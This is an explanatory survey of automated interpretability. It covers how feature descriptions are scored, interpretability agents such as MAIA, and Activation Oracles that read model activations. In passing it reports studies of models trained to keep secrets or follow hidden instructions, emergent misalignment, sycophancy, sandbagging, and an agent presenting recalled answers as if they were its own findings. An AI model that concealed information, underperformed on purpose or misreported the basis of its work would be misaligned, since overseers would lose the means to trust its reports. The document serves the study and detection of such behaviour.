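
x = Dz + noise

where z records which few of many possible properties the token has, and the columns of D are the directions for those properties. If a layer multiplies x by random weights W, the result is

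Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

The directions are different, but z is the same and just as sparse. Real layers do more than multiply, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve this kind of structure and may sharpen it. They leave open which effect matters more in Pythia.

One feature from their random networks had the word "tasks" in all three of its strongest examples, including one about the tasks of mitochondria. Llama described it as responding mostly to nouns for tasks, responsibilities or jobs, often in a professional setting. The description is wordy but roughly right about what activates the feature.

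Another feature was active on "Stark" in the names of Tony Stark, the Starkville symphony orchestra and a lighting designer's firm called Stark Raving Solutions. Llama described it as "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Every weight in that network was random, so it can't have learned anything about authority. The idea came from Llama, and a reader could easily mistake the same description for a discovery if it were about a trained model.

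A high score is therefore evidence that a description predicts where a feature is active. The "tasks" example shows that this can be just as true of a random network as of a trained one. A high score isn't evidence that the model learned the described concept in training, or that it uses the concept for anything.

### Replies to the random-network result

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. Features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. The average score hides this difference, because features that respond to a single word are easy to describe and raise the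 average in any network. Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

According to a comment in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers similarly consider the result valid but think the pipeline that writes and scores the descriptions partly explains it. That explanation defends sparse autoencoders better than it defends the score, because readers given only an average score of this kind couldn't tell whether the features came from a trained network.

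The opposite experiment gives a similar result. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and made part of the sparse autoencoder random. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random, in another they let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start, and in a third they fixed at random the weights that determine which contexts activate each feature. These versions scored about as well as fully trained sparse autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test where researchers use features to edit what the model does.

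The partly random versions could still learn whatever Korznikov and colleagues hadn't fixed, and they worked on a model that had learned a great deal, so they may well have found something real. But the small gap makes it hard to argue from a score of 0.90 that a sparse autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. The team also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four designs tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones.

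### One model writes the description and a similar one marks it

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write descriptions and to simulate neurons, and Heap and colleagues used the same Llama model for both jobs. This makes the check partly circular, but not completely, because the real activity comes from the target model. If GPT-4's description is that a neuron responds to pizza, and it actually responds to trains, the predictions will be bad even if GPT-4 is biased toward its own description.

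The circularity arises when GPT-4 interprets its own descriptions. Huang and colleagues point out that more than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons contain the phrase "related to", which can be ambiguous. For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food, or only the ingredients of a pizza, or both. A person would have to guess which is meant. A second copy of GPT-4 also has to guess, but it is likely to guess in the same way as the copy that wrote the phrase. A high score then shows that the description works for GPT-4, but it may still mislead a person.

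In the extreme case, a model could write descriptions in a private code that another copy could use to make good predictions but that people would misunderstand. Atkinson and Feucht say that the OpenAI team considered this and checked that people also preferred the high-scoring descriptions. The human ratings that Paulo and colleagues collected are also evidence against such a code, though a correlation of 0.69 is still compatible with considerable disagreement.

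A language model used as the scorer can also give a good description a low score because it fails to apply the description correctly. OpenAI's simulator was less accurate than people, and Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers gave lower scores. If the active and silent texts differ in some obvious way, such as their layout, the scorer could also do well by learning to tell them apart without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is about shortcuts of this general kind in the test data.

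### How researchers label features now

Researchers still use the 2023 method, with newer models. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite describes each feature in at most 20 words. The same model then checks the description by predicting how strongly the feature is active in each of 50 documents. *DECODE* (2026) warns that models are prone to writing unfaithful descriptions of features, and notes that the usual ways of auditing these descriptions also rely on language models.

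*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more independent check. A Qwen model and a Mistral model, from different companies, each write descriptions and grade the other's. Shared habits of phrasing should matter less, although both models presumably learned from a lot of the same text. The test also includes texts where the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. These address the problem with "2001", because a description that covers too much will lead to wrong predictions on them.

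*C²R* (2026) compares its marker with people. The marker, GPT-5-mini, predicted whether features would be active on texts that the explainer hadn't seen. Its answers matched people's 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. The correlation is probably more informative, because if features are inactive on most of the texts, a marker can match people very often just by answering "no". When GPT-5 repeated the scoring, its scores had correlations between 0.81 and 0.94 with the original ones. The comparison with people is the stronger check, because two models from the same company may well make the same mistakes.

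The risk of circularity is greater when a model judges an explanation directly, without predicting any activity. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an agent that describes both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. A model then rates the connection between the two descriptions from one to five. The model is given evidence, but its rating is still an opinion. The researchers also collected ratings from people, who weren't shown the model's ratings so that they wouldn't be influenced by them.

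*NeuronScope* (2026) has several agents revise their description of a neuron in response to its measured activity, and reports higher correlation scores than methods that write a description once. Revision should help with neurons that respond to several things. But if a description like "days of the week" can score well when the neuron doesn't respond to most of the days, optimising for the score won't necessarily correct the description.

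Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, replace the explainer's example texts with the feature's direction, which they insert into a language model's activations. They then train the model's later layers to put the direction into words. They think descriptions inferred from a model's observed behaviour tend to be superficial, and that collecting the examples takes too much computing. The trained model can describe features unseen in training, including features from separately trained sparse autoencoders and, with a small added component, from other language models. Because it sees no example texts, it must get its description from the direction itself or from what it learned in training.

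## AI agents tested on components whose function is known

GPT-4 could use only a fixed set of texts when it wrote "days of the week" as the explanation for a neuron that does not respond to "Thursday". A model that could choose its own inputs might have tried that word and noticed the mistake. An agent is a language model that can run such tests. It takes a step, usually by writing and running code, and uses the result to decide on the next step.

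*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues at MIT, 2024) presents MAIA, an agent that investigates parts of vision models, which are networks that process images. MAIA runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

### How MAIA investigates a neuron

MAIA often begins by finding the 15 photographs in a large collection that activate the neuron most, with the responsible region of each highlighted. It then lists several hypotheses about what the neuron responds to and writes a short program to test them.

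In one investigation, MAIA tested whether a neuron responded to bow ties regardless of who wore them. It had an image generator draw a bow tie on a pet and another on a child. A neuron for bow ties should be active on both pictures, while a neuron for dressed-up children should be active only on the second. MAIA can also edit a picture, for example by replacing the bow tie with a plain shirt, while changing little else. After each experiment, it revises its hypotheses and writes another program, until it is confident enough to give a description and a short label.

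MAIA chooses its own tests and can choose poorly. In one run, it generated an underwater picture that activated the neuron more strongly than the photographs had. It then stopped testing and gave a description too specific to that picture. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias. To limit it, they let MAIA ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V that hasn't seen the hypotheses to describe the highlighted regions. MAIA's tools can also give misleading results. For example, the image generator may draw a flag when MAIA asks for a flagpole without one.

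Researchers still use this design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's tools for newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a compact version of the design to label visual concepts and prompts the agent to conclude after 25 rounds. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) applies a similar loop of testing and refinement to sparse autoencoder features in language models.

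### Functions that researchers wrote themselves

Nobody has a known correct description of a trained neuron to check an agent's answer against. The MIT group had therefore already built FIND (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), a set of components whose behavior is known, and used it to test earlier agents. FIND contains more than 2,000 functions, and an agent can run them on any input but can't see their code. Some functions do arithmetic and some rearrange letters. In others, a language model called Vicuna simulates a neuron or a larger module. It might score words by how closely they relate to a concept, or give the capital of any country except those in South America.

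One of the concepts was road transport. GPT-4, acting as the agent, first tried "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house", and only "car" scored high, at 0.98 out of 1. Next it tried some words for emotions along with "bicycle", which scored 0.41, and "airplane", which scored almost zero. To test whether the function responds to transport, it then tried "bus" (0.98), "train" (0.13) and "boat" (almost zero). In the last round "motorcycle" scored 0.95 and "scooter" 0.54, while "helicopter", "submarine" and "spaceship" scored almost zero. GPT-4 finally described the function as responding to ground transportation vehicles. This is close, but the description also covers trains, and GPT-4 didn't follow up on the low score for "train".

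An agent can also run a good experiment and misread it. In another case the function was

f(x) = −4.5 tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)) + 5.2

which stays near 9.7 for low values of x, drops steeply around 5.7, and stays near 0.7 after that. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50. It saw 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, so the location of the drop was in its data. It then reported that the function falls between −6 and 0.

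FIND scores such answers by running the agent's code, g, and comparing it with the real function:

error = E[(f − g)²] / E[f²]

E is the average over inputs from −128 to 128, and an error below 0.1 counts as a success. GPT-4's code is badly wrong for only about a dozen whole numbers in that range, so its error is about 0.04. An answer can therefore pass even if it puts the function's only interesting feature in the wrong place.

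The best agent nevertheless failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. GPT-4's success rates varied a good deal with the type of function and the test:

| Type of function | Test | Agent alone | Fixed examples only | Agent given the examples first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers | Code is close to the function | 33% | – | – |
| Letters | Code gives exactly the right output | 23% | – | – |
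| Letters | Description fits sample outputs | 82% | – | – |
| Concepts | Description fits sample words | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Factual relations | Description fits sample outputs | 78% | 74% | 92% |

To test a description in words, another model reads it and picks the matching example out of three, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. This test is easier to pass than the test of code, which partly explains why GPT-4 scored 82% on the letter functions when it described them and 23% when it had to reproduce them in code.

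Agents usually had more trouble with functions that combined two operations than with simple ones, and they could miss a small region where a function behaved differently. They also struggled with narrow concepts such as arachnids or *The New York Times*, because they tended to start by testing words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which all score low. Giving them a list of ten examples, two of them relevant, largely solved this problem. But GPT-4 did no better on concepts when it could also run its own experiments than when it only read the list. Experiments helped more with factual relations, where an agent has to find exceptions as well as the general rule.

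The 48% figure is for a 2023 model, and newer models may do much better. GPT-4 itself succeeded on almost three times as many numeric functions as GPT-3.5. The weakest models tested, from the Llama 2 family, often invented a function's output instead of running the function. An investigator who read only these models' final descriptions could have thought they were based on experiments.

### Built neurons and compiled networks

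To test MAIA, Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial vision neurons from software that finds a named object in a picture. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes, and others to either of two, such as trains or instruments. A third kind responds to a concept only when another is also present, such as a dog with a leash.

People who saw the correct label then chose the better of two descriptions. They preferred MAIA's description 73% of the time when the other came from MILAN, an older system that describes a fixed set of images, and 53% of the time when it came from human experts, who had used MAIA's tools on a quarter of the neurons. MAIA was therefore about level with the experts, but these comparisons don't show how often either was right, because the better of two descriptions can still be wrong.

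The FIND functions and the artificial neurons have no internal workings that resemble a language model's. *Tracr* (2023) offers a closer match by compiling readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Researchers know what each part of the network does because they wrote the program, so they can apply an interpretability method to the network and compare the result with the code. But compiled networks are less realistic than trained ones, and according to the paper, nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

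*InterpBench* (2024) partly closes this gap. It trains 86 small transformers to contain known circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out a task. Most of these circuits were generated with Tracr. The benchmark tests methods for finding circuits, a step that comes before describing what their parts do. Its networks are realistic for their size, but each contains only one circuit, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components.

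### From built components to trained ones

InterpBench argues that its benchmark is a worst-case test, because a method that can't find the right circuit in these small networks won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. That seems reasonable for most methods, though one designed for large networks might fail on small ones and still work on large ones. Success on the benchmark is weaker evidence than failure, because an ordinarily trained network can be harder to interpret in ways the benchmark leaves out.

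One difficulty with these tests is the choice of functions. Rott Shaham and colleagues took the concepts for their artificial neurons from labels that people had given to trained neurons, and used only those their software could detect. They couldn't build a neuron for edges, or one for the pattern of spokes that flower petals share with bicycle wheels. Tests like this can't include functions nobody has thought of, although finding those functions is a large part of the case for AI readers. An artificial neuron also has a correct short description by design, which many trained neurons lack.

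MAIA's results on trained neurons suggest that the difference matters. People read a description of a neuron and had to pick the set of images that strongly activated it out of four sets, so guessing would give 25%. The three vision models were trained in different ways:

| Vision model | MILAN's descriptions | MAIA's descriptions | Experts' descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-152 | 66% | 79% | 85% |
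| CLIP | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| DINO | 48% | 67% | 81% |

MAIA beat the older system on all three models but did worse than the experts, most clearly on DINO. It had matched the experts on the built neurons. The two tests differ, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but they give no reason to assume that an agent will do as well on components of trained models as on built ones.

A more practical experiment gives better grounds for trusting MAIA on trained neurons. The researchers trained a network to recognise four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed usually appeared against its own kind of background. They then had MAIA examine 50 neurons and pick those that responded to a breed whatever the background, and it picked 22. A classifier that used only these neurons got 83.7% right on pictures with the backgrounds changed, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 75.7% for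 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method. No language model scored this test. The result shows that MAIA could tell useful neurons from misleading ones, but not that it could describe each one correctly.

### Repeating an analysis that people have published

Researchers can also test an agent on a trained network if people have already worked out what its components do. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. Most components were attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer.

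The best-known circuit handles indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which GPT-2 should continue a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In one run, the agent studied head 9 in layer 9. It first noticed that when Gregory was giving something, the head put 0.81 of its attention on Joseph, the other person. The agent proposed five explanations, including that the head might attend to the recipient of a gift, to anyone who isn't acting, or just to a name at a certain position.

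To separate these explanations, the agent wrote new sentences, replacing giving with talking, swapping the order of the names and adding a third person. It also replaced the head's output on one sentence with its output on another, much as Huang and colleagues did with neurons, to see how GPT-2's prediction changed. It concluded that the head finds the person who isn't acting and promotes that name as the next word. It also claimed that this specialization "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments had tested.

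According to the published analysis, this head is a "name mover", which copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence, while other heads in earlier layers steer attention away from the person acting. The agent examined each head separately, so it may have credited this one with work that the others do.

GPT-5 then graded the agent's answers by matching each to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. This test is lenient when a circuit has few descriptions. One circuit has only two groups of components, so random matching would be right about half the time. The agent also sorted the components into groups, which the researchers compared with the published groups.

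The agent did fairly well by these measures, though its answers were usually not a perfect match. A simpler system did about as well by giving the same Claude model a fixed set of experimental results and asking for an answer in one step. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component, but its extra experiments did not consistently raise its scores. Haklay and colleagues still see its ability to test and refine hypotheses as an advantage, but a score based only on the final answer does not measure that ability.

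### When the published answer is a poor guide

Some disagreements may be the fault of the published analysis. In Pythia, one of the models studied, researchers had labelled a head as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label described the head's role in the IOI task, so this result doesn't refute it, but does suggest it is incomplete. In another circuit, several heads that supposedly retrieve the correct object often failed to do so. An agent that described such heads accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the published labels.

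Agreement is also hard to interpret, because Claude had learned some of the answers in training. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it named the paper and correctly listed all three name mover heads. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. During the analysis, however, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, most of its descriptions didn't use the paper's terms, and its answers were imperfect, so a reader could easily have taken them for independent work.

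Claude said it didn't recognise a different circuit, which tracks which object is in which box. But when given a single example sentence, it guessed a method much like the published one. Excluding circuits that a model can recite would therefore not be enough, because a plausible guess can also earn marks.

To find out whether Claude relied on its memory, the researchers corrupted the experimental results for the IOI task. They mixed each result with a randomly shuffled version of itself:

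(1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

The scores of both systems hardly fell until α passed 0.7, then fell sharply. If Claude were only reciting from memory, its score should barely change as α rises, so memory alone can't explain the scores.

The agent may have withstood the noise through careful analysis alone, or prior knowledge of the answer may have helped it. If shuffling moves the 0.81 of attention on Joseph to another word, then at α = 0.7 Joseph keeps about 0.24 and the wrong word gets about 0.57. The wrong word therefore gets more attention in that sentence. But it changes from sentence to sentence, while the recipient always gets some attention, so a careful analyst could still find the pattern over many sentences. An agent that already knew the answer would find it more easily. The drop at high noise doesn't rule out prior knowledge, because the agent was told to base its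 conclusions only on experimental results, and by then those results supported a different answer.

### A test without a published answer

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no human analysis. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model. An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (KQ) and another that determines what it writes (OV). The researchers swap each set in turn between two heads and measure how far the model's predictions for the next token change. The distance between the heads is

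dist = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the predictions stay the same and grows as they diverge. A good grouping should put heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head as

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the head's average distance to its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group.

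On the five circuits tested this way, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, better than random but mostly worse than the published ones. On four of the circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to match the published groups more closely. On the fifth, the IOI circuit in Pythia, there was almost no relation.

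The target model's behaviour determines the score, so a generous judge or a mistaken human label can't raise it. But Claude would score just as high by remembering a grouping as by discovering it. On the IOI circuit in GPT-2, which Claude could recite, the best run of the simpler system scored 0.21, the same as the published grouping. Researchers could avoid this problem by using unpublished circuits. Even then, the swaps would test only whether the agent had grouped the right heads together, not whether it had described their function correctly.

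## Activation Oracles, which answer questions about activations

An Activation Oracle receives one or more activations from a target model together with a question, such as "What is the secret word?", and writes an answer. MAIA and similar agents instead run experiments on a component to find out what it does. An oracle is quicker and takes less expertise to use, but it runs no experiments, so the user has no record of them to check the answer against.

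### From untrained copies to trained readers

The earliest versions, Patchscopes and SelfIE (both from 2024), needed no training. They insert an activation from the target model into a prompt for an unmodified copy of that model. The prompt might ask for the meaning of a word, with the activation in the word's place. The copy has never learned to read an activation from a middle layer as if it were a word, so it may not make sense of it.

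Late in 2024, Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt trained a reader model to answer questions about a target model's activations, a task they called LatentQA. Their training data came from conversations in which the target model had instructions to follow, such as to act like a pirate. The reader learned to answer questions about the target's behaviour using activations from these conversations. Other groups trained similar readers to describe sparse autoencoder features, or what a model believes about its user. These readers could handle new examples similar to their training data, but researchers hadn't tested them on very different tasks or compared them with other methods on such tasks.

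Karvonen and colleagues wanted a reader that could answer any question about an activation. In December 2025 they presented Activation Oracles for four target models: Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. They kept the LatentQA data and added two other kinds of training task.

### One example, from text to answer

One of the training texts is "The city of Paris is in Italy." The researchers run Qwen3-8B on this sentence and save the activation of a token near the end, for instance from layer 18, halfway through the model. They then write a prompt for the oracle that gives the layer number, a placeholder and a question: "Layer 18: ? Is this statement true?" The first question mark is the placeholder. To supply ten activations, they write ten placeholders.

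The oracle begins to process this prompt like any other text. After its second layer, the placeholder has an activation of its own, h. The researchers add the target model's activation, v, after scaling it to the same length as h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 20). The length of h is 5, so v shrinks to the same length, becoming (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). If v were (0, 2000), the sum would still be (3, 9). The oracle therefore receives the direction of an activation but not its length, and it can accept activations from different layers without further adjustment. An earlier version replaced h instead of adding to it, and the activations became up to 100,000 times longer during training.

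The oracle's other layers process the altered prompt, and the oracle writes an answer. The correct answer is "no", so training makes "no" more likely by changing a small set of added weights. Switching these weights off turns the oracle back into the target model, so a single network can produce the activations and then read them. For Qwen3-8B, training took about ten hours on one graphics processor.

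### Where the training answers come from

The full training set has about a million examples:

| Training task | Examples | Typical question | Source of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions (LatentQA data) | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | A model that can read the instructions |
| Yes-or-no questions | 336,000 | Is this statement true? | Labels from seven existing datasets |
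| Nearby text | 600,000 | Which tokens came before this? | The text itself |

The third task needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from any collection of text.

None of these training answers comes from the target model's state. If Qwen3-8B mistakenly believed that Paris was in Italy, the correct answer in training would still be "no". The oracle is trained to be right about Paris, whatever the target model believes. The facts and the model's beliefs usually agree on easy sentences, which is also why the direct translator and the human simulator in the SmartVault example got the same score.

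An oracle might also infer something that the target model hasn't. In its summary of the work, Anthropic gives the example of an oracle that infers a user is Irish from clues that the target model represented but never combined.

The LatentQA answers can also include generic phrases, which an oracle trained on them learns to produce. In an example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce, a user asks an assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics in its next response. The assistant agrees, and the user asks whether there is a thought-provoking idea it would like to discuss. The oracle has to say how the assistant engages the user. The dataset's answer is that the assistant presents paradoxes involving quantum mechanics, "sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry". The activations may well contain information about quantum mechanics, but the words about curiosity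 would fit almost any helpful reply.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* criticises the dataset on similar grounds. The dataset's answers are often hard to recover from the activations, so training on them may reward guessing. In addition, many of the questions are about details of the user's prompt rather than the target model's own reasoning.

### The secret word

The best evidence for the oracles comes from models trained to keep a secret. A separate group of researchers had trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play Taboo, a game in which a player hints at a word without saying it. Each copy had its own word, such as "gold" or "moon". The word never appeared in the training data, so each copy had to infer it from the hints.

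Karvonen and colleagues gave each copy a prompt that demanded the secret word, and the copy replied without revealing it. They then gave the oracle the activations from the prompt and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals, which is based on the logit lens.

Another test used Gemma models that had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it. The oracle named the gender correctly about 97% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. In a third test, Llama 3.3 70B followed instructions hidden in code in its prompt and refused to disclose them. The oracle recovered 59% of the instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

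Black-box methods use only what a model writes. The best one had the target model write the user's message, beginning with words such as "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on the secret word and on gender, but did worse on the hidden instructions.

These results are impressive because the oracle had learned only from the original Gemma and Llama, before anyone gave them secrets. The earlier methods also used procedures of up to four steps, tuned by hand for each task, while for the oracle the researchers wrote two questions per task and kept the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. Still, an oracle that names the right word 21% of the time is usually wrong, and nothing in a single answer shows whether it is correct.

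### A change made by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset. If the dataset contains bad advice on one subject, the model sometimes starts to behave badly on others, for instance by recommending self-harm. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Karvonen and colleagues made six models by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B separately on risky financial advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports, and bad medical advice. Half of each training set was ordinary chat, to make the change harder to detect.

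They then gave the original and the fine-tuned model the same harmless request, for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. For each of the first ten tokens, they subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's:

v = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

Whatever the two models share, including the barista, should mostly cancel out. The researchers gave these differences to the oracle and asked it to describe what was happening in the text. GPT-5 read ten of the oracle's answers, and in some runs could also question both models, before writing a hypothesis about the fine-tuning. A smaller model scored the hypothesis from 1 to 5.

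The average score was about 2, the same as for an earlier method that needs tuning for each task and slightly higher than for black-box methods. A score of 2 means only that GPT-5 identified the subject, such as finance, without saying that the advice was bad, though Anthropic describes the oracles as able to uncover misalignment.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that a higher score may have been impossible, because only one of the six models behaved badly outside its subject. This seems too generous. The models still gave bad advice on their own subjects, so GPT-5 could have earned a 3 by naming the subject and hinting that something was wrong with the training, or a 4 by saying outright that it was unsafe.

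On more ordinary tasks, asking the target model may work as well as using the oracle. In a single example, which the researchers didn't pursue, Qwen3-8B described the film *Her* and got three of fourteen details wrong. The oracle marked three statements as doubtful, and two of them were errors. Asking Qwen3-8B follow-up questions about its own statements worked about equally well.

### The effect of more varied training data

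To test whether the added training tasks helped, Karvonen and colleagues compared an untrained copy, an oracle trained only on the LatentQA data, one also trained on the yes-or-no questions, and one trained on all three tasks. Across twelve combinations of target model and test, the oracle trained on all three tasks did best in ten and was within the margin of error of the best result in the other two.

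In one test, the researchers fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional characters, then supplied only a character's name and asked the oracle for facts such as the character's favourite food. On the open models, the full oracle answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for the untrained copy. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, but did little better than chance when the same facts came up in yes-or-no questions.

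The full mixture is also larger, so the improvement might have come from quantity alone. To test this, the researchers trained two oracles for Qwen3-8B on 400,000 examples each. One learned from the instruction data and the yes-or-no questions, while 60% of the other's examples involved predicting nearby text. The oracle with more varied training did better on most tests, and one trained on the full million examples did better still. Variety and quantity both seem to help, at least for this model.

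The gains from variety were uneven, however. On the three secret-keeping tests, an oracle trained on the LatentQA data alone was about as good as the best earlier methods that look inside the model. It was also less dependable, scoring 91% on the gender test with the best training step size but 65% with the next best.

More training data of one kind can even make an oracle worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6, first on recovering earlier text and then on the LatentQA questions. On one test, the oracles trained on two or three million pieces of text ignored the question and tried to reproduce the earlier text.

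### Vague and invented answers

In March 2026, researchers reported that the released oracles were hard to use. They had tried the oracles on a range of safety-related tasks, mostly with the larger Qwen3 32B as the target model. They asked 77 questions about its reasoning on mathematics, physics and logic problems, and a Claude model judged 49% of the answers vague or generic. A vague answer can seem right because it would fit many other problems too.

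Other answers were specific but wrong. When the target model was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle wrote about hen houses. When the users asked it to predict the answer to a sum before the target model gave one, it kept offering 10 and 12, even when the answer was 138 or −8,369. The users cautioned that the right number might have ranked high among the oracle's candidates, which they hadn't checked.

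They also tested whether the oracle could tell when the target model had changed its answer to please the user. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that the oracle gives "yes" a higher score on a random case where the answer is yes than on a random case where it is no. Guessing gives 0.5. The oracle scored 0.60 and a probe scored 0.77, but they had tested the probe on its own training examples, which inflates its score.

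They also had some successes. When they steered the target model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's text. They remained optimistic about the general approach.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026) was partly a response to these complaints. It argues that some of the poor results came from how people score yes-or-no answers. Oracles based on Qwen tend to say "no" whatever the question. Suppose an oracle gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 whenever the model is flattering the user and 0.1 whenever it isn't. These probabilities separate the cases perfectly, but both are below 0.5, so the oracle always answers "no" and is right only half the time on a balanced test. On a flattery test of this kind, the original oracle was right 50% of the time but had an AUC of 0.83.

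This is a fair point about what the oracle can detect, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. The users' figure of 0.60 was already an AUC, so a bias toward answering "no" can't explain it. And someone who asks about a single conversation sees only the "no". To use the probabilities, they would need other cases with known answers to set a threshold.

The paper also changes the training, most effectively by replacing the LatentQA data. To make the new data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a passage of the target model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but possible to answer from its activations. The correct answer depends on what the target model wrote next, which is closer to the model's own thinking than a label from a dataset. An oracle might still answer correctly by guessing how the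 reasoning continues.

The other changes were to train on text the target model had written, to supply activations from five neighbouring layers, and to double the strength at which those activations enter the oracle. In the two-number example, doubling would turn (3, 9) into (3, 14).

To measure the effect, the researchers built AObench, a set of eleven tests. The tests include naming a Taboo word, predicting a number, recognising that a problem lacks necessary information, and saying whether the target model is about to revise its reasoning. The researchers adjusted the scores so that guessing gets 0. The original recipe scored 0.244, the new question data raised this to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435.

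The new questions at first increased hallucinations, apparently because an oracle that makes more specific claims has more chances to be wrong. With the later changes, the score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The score for specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. The researchers say that the improved oracles are marginally more capable and substantially easier to use, but still hallucinate frequently.

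This is hard to fix. The researchers tried to go further by rewarding the oracle for answers that a language model judged specific, insightful and not obviously wrong. Some scores went up and others went down. The judge couldn't reliably tell good answers from bad ones, so the training couldn't reliably reward true answers. The researchers also trained oracles on particular tasks, and these often matched a linear probe but never clearly beat it.

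Users can still reduce errors without retraining by supplying more activations, because the relevant information may be spread over many tokens. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to change course, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own when it answered the same question from the full text.

Another precaution is to ask the same question several times. On the Taboo test, an oracle that received a single activation was right 46.6% of the time. The researchers took ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. The oracle was right in 94.3% of these, but they made up only 19.4% of all cases. These answers are a much better basis for an investigation, provided the oracle doesn't make the same mistake every time.

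### Answers that depend on the wording

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording a question moved their oracles' scores up or down by about 10%. In one test about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, they could ask the oracle "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The activations are the same for both questions, so any difference in the score comes from the wording.

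The second wording also suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an oracle can build a false answer around a cue in the question, which makes its hallucinations harder to recognise. When they asked one oracle about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it confidently gave an unrelated explanation about making a brand name memorable.

Some invented figures show how much a leading question can matter. Suppose one user in 21 is a native Russian speaker. If an oracle asked "Is the user Russian?" says yes for 90% of the Russian speakers and 30% of everyone else, its "yes" multiplies the odds by three:

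(1/20) × (0.90/0.30) = 3/20, or a probability of 13%

If the question is "What is the user's first language?", the oracle might answer "Russian" for only 60% of the Russian speakers, but for 2% of everyone else:

(1/20) × (0.60/0.02) = 30/20, or a probability of 60%

The open question misses more Russian speakers, but an answer of "Russian" is much stronger evidence. An investigator still has to know to ask about language, which is one reason to build readers that don't need a question.

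All of these oracles' training questions came from the LatentQA data, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this narrow set of questions probably made both faults worse. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* also reports that several of its measures depend on how a question is phrased, so more varied training doesn't seem to remove the problem.

### Blind spots

The secret-keeping tests used oracles trained on the original model. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles trained on the activations of the model under investigation gave worse results than those trained on the original model.

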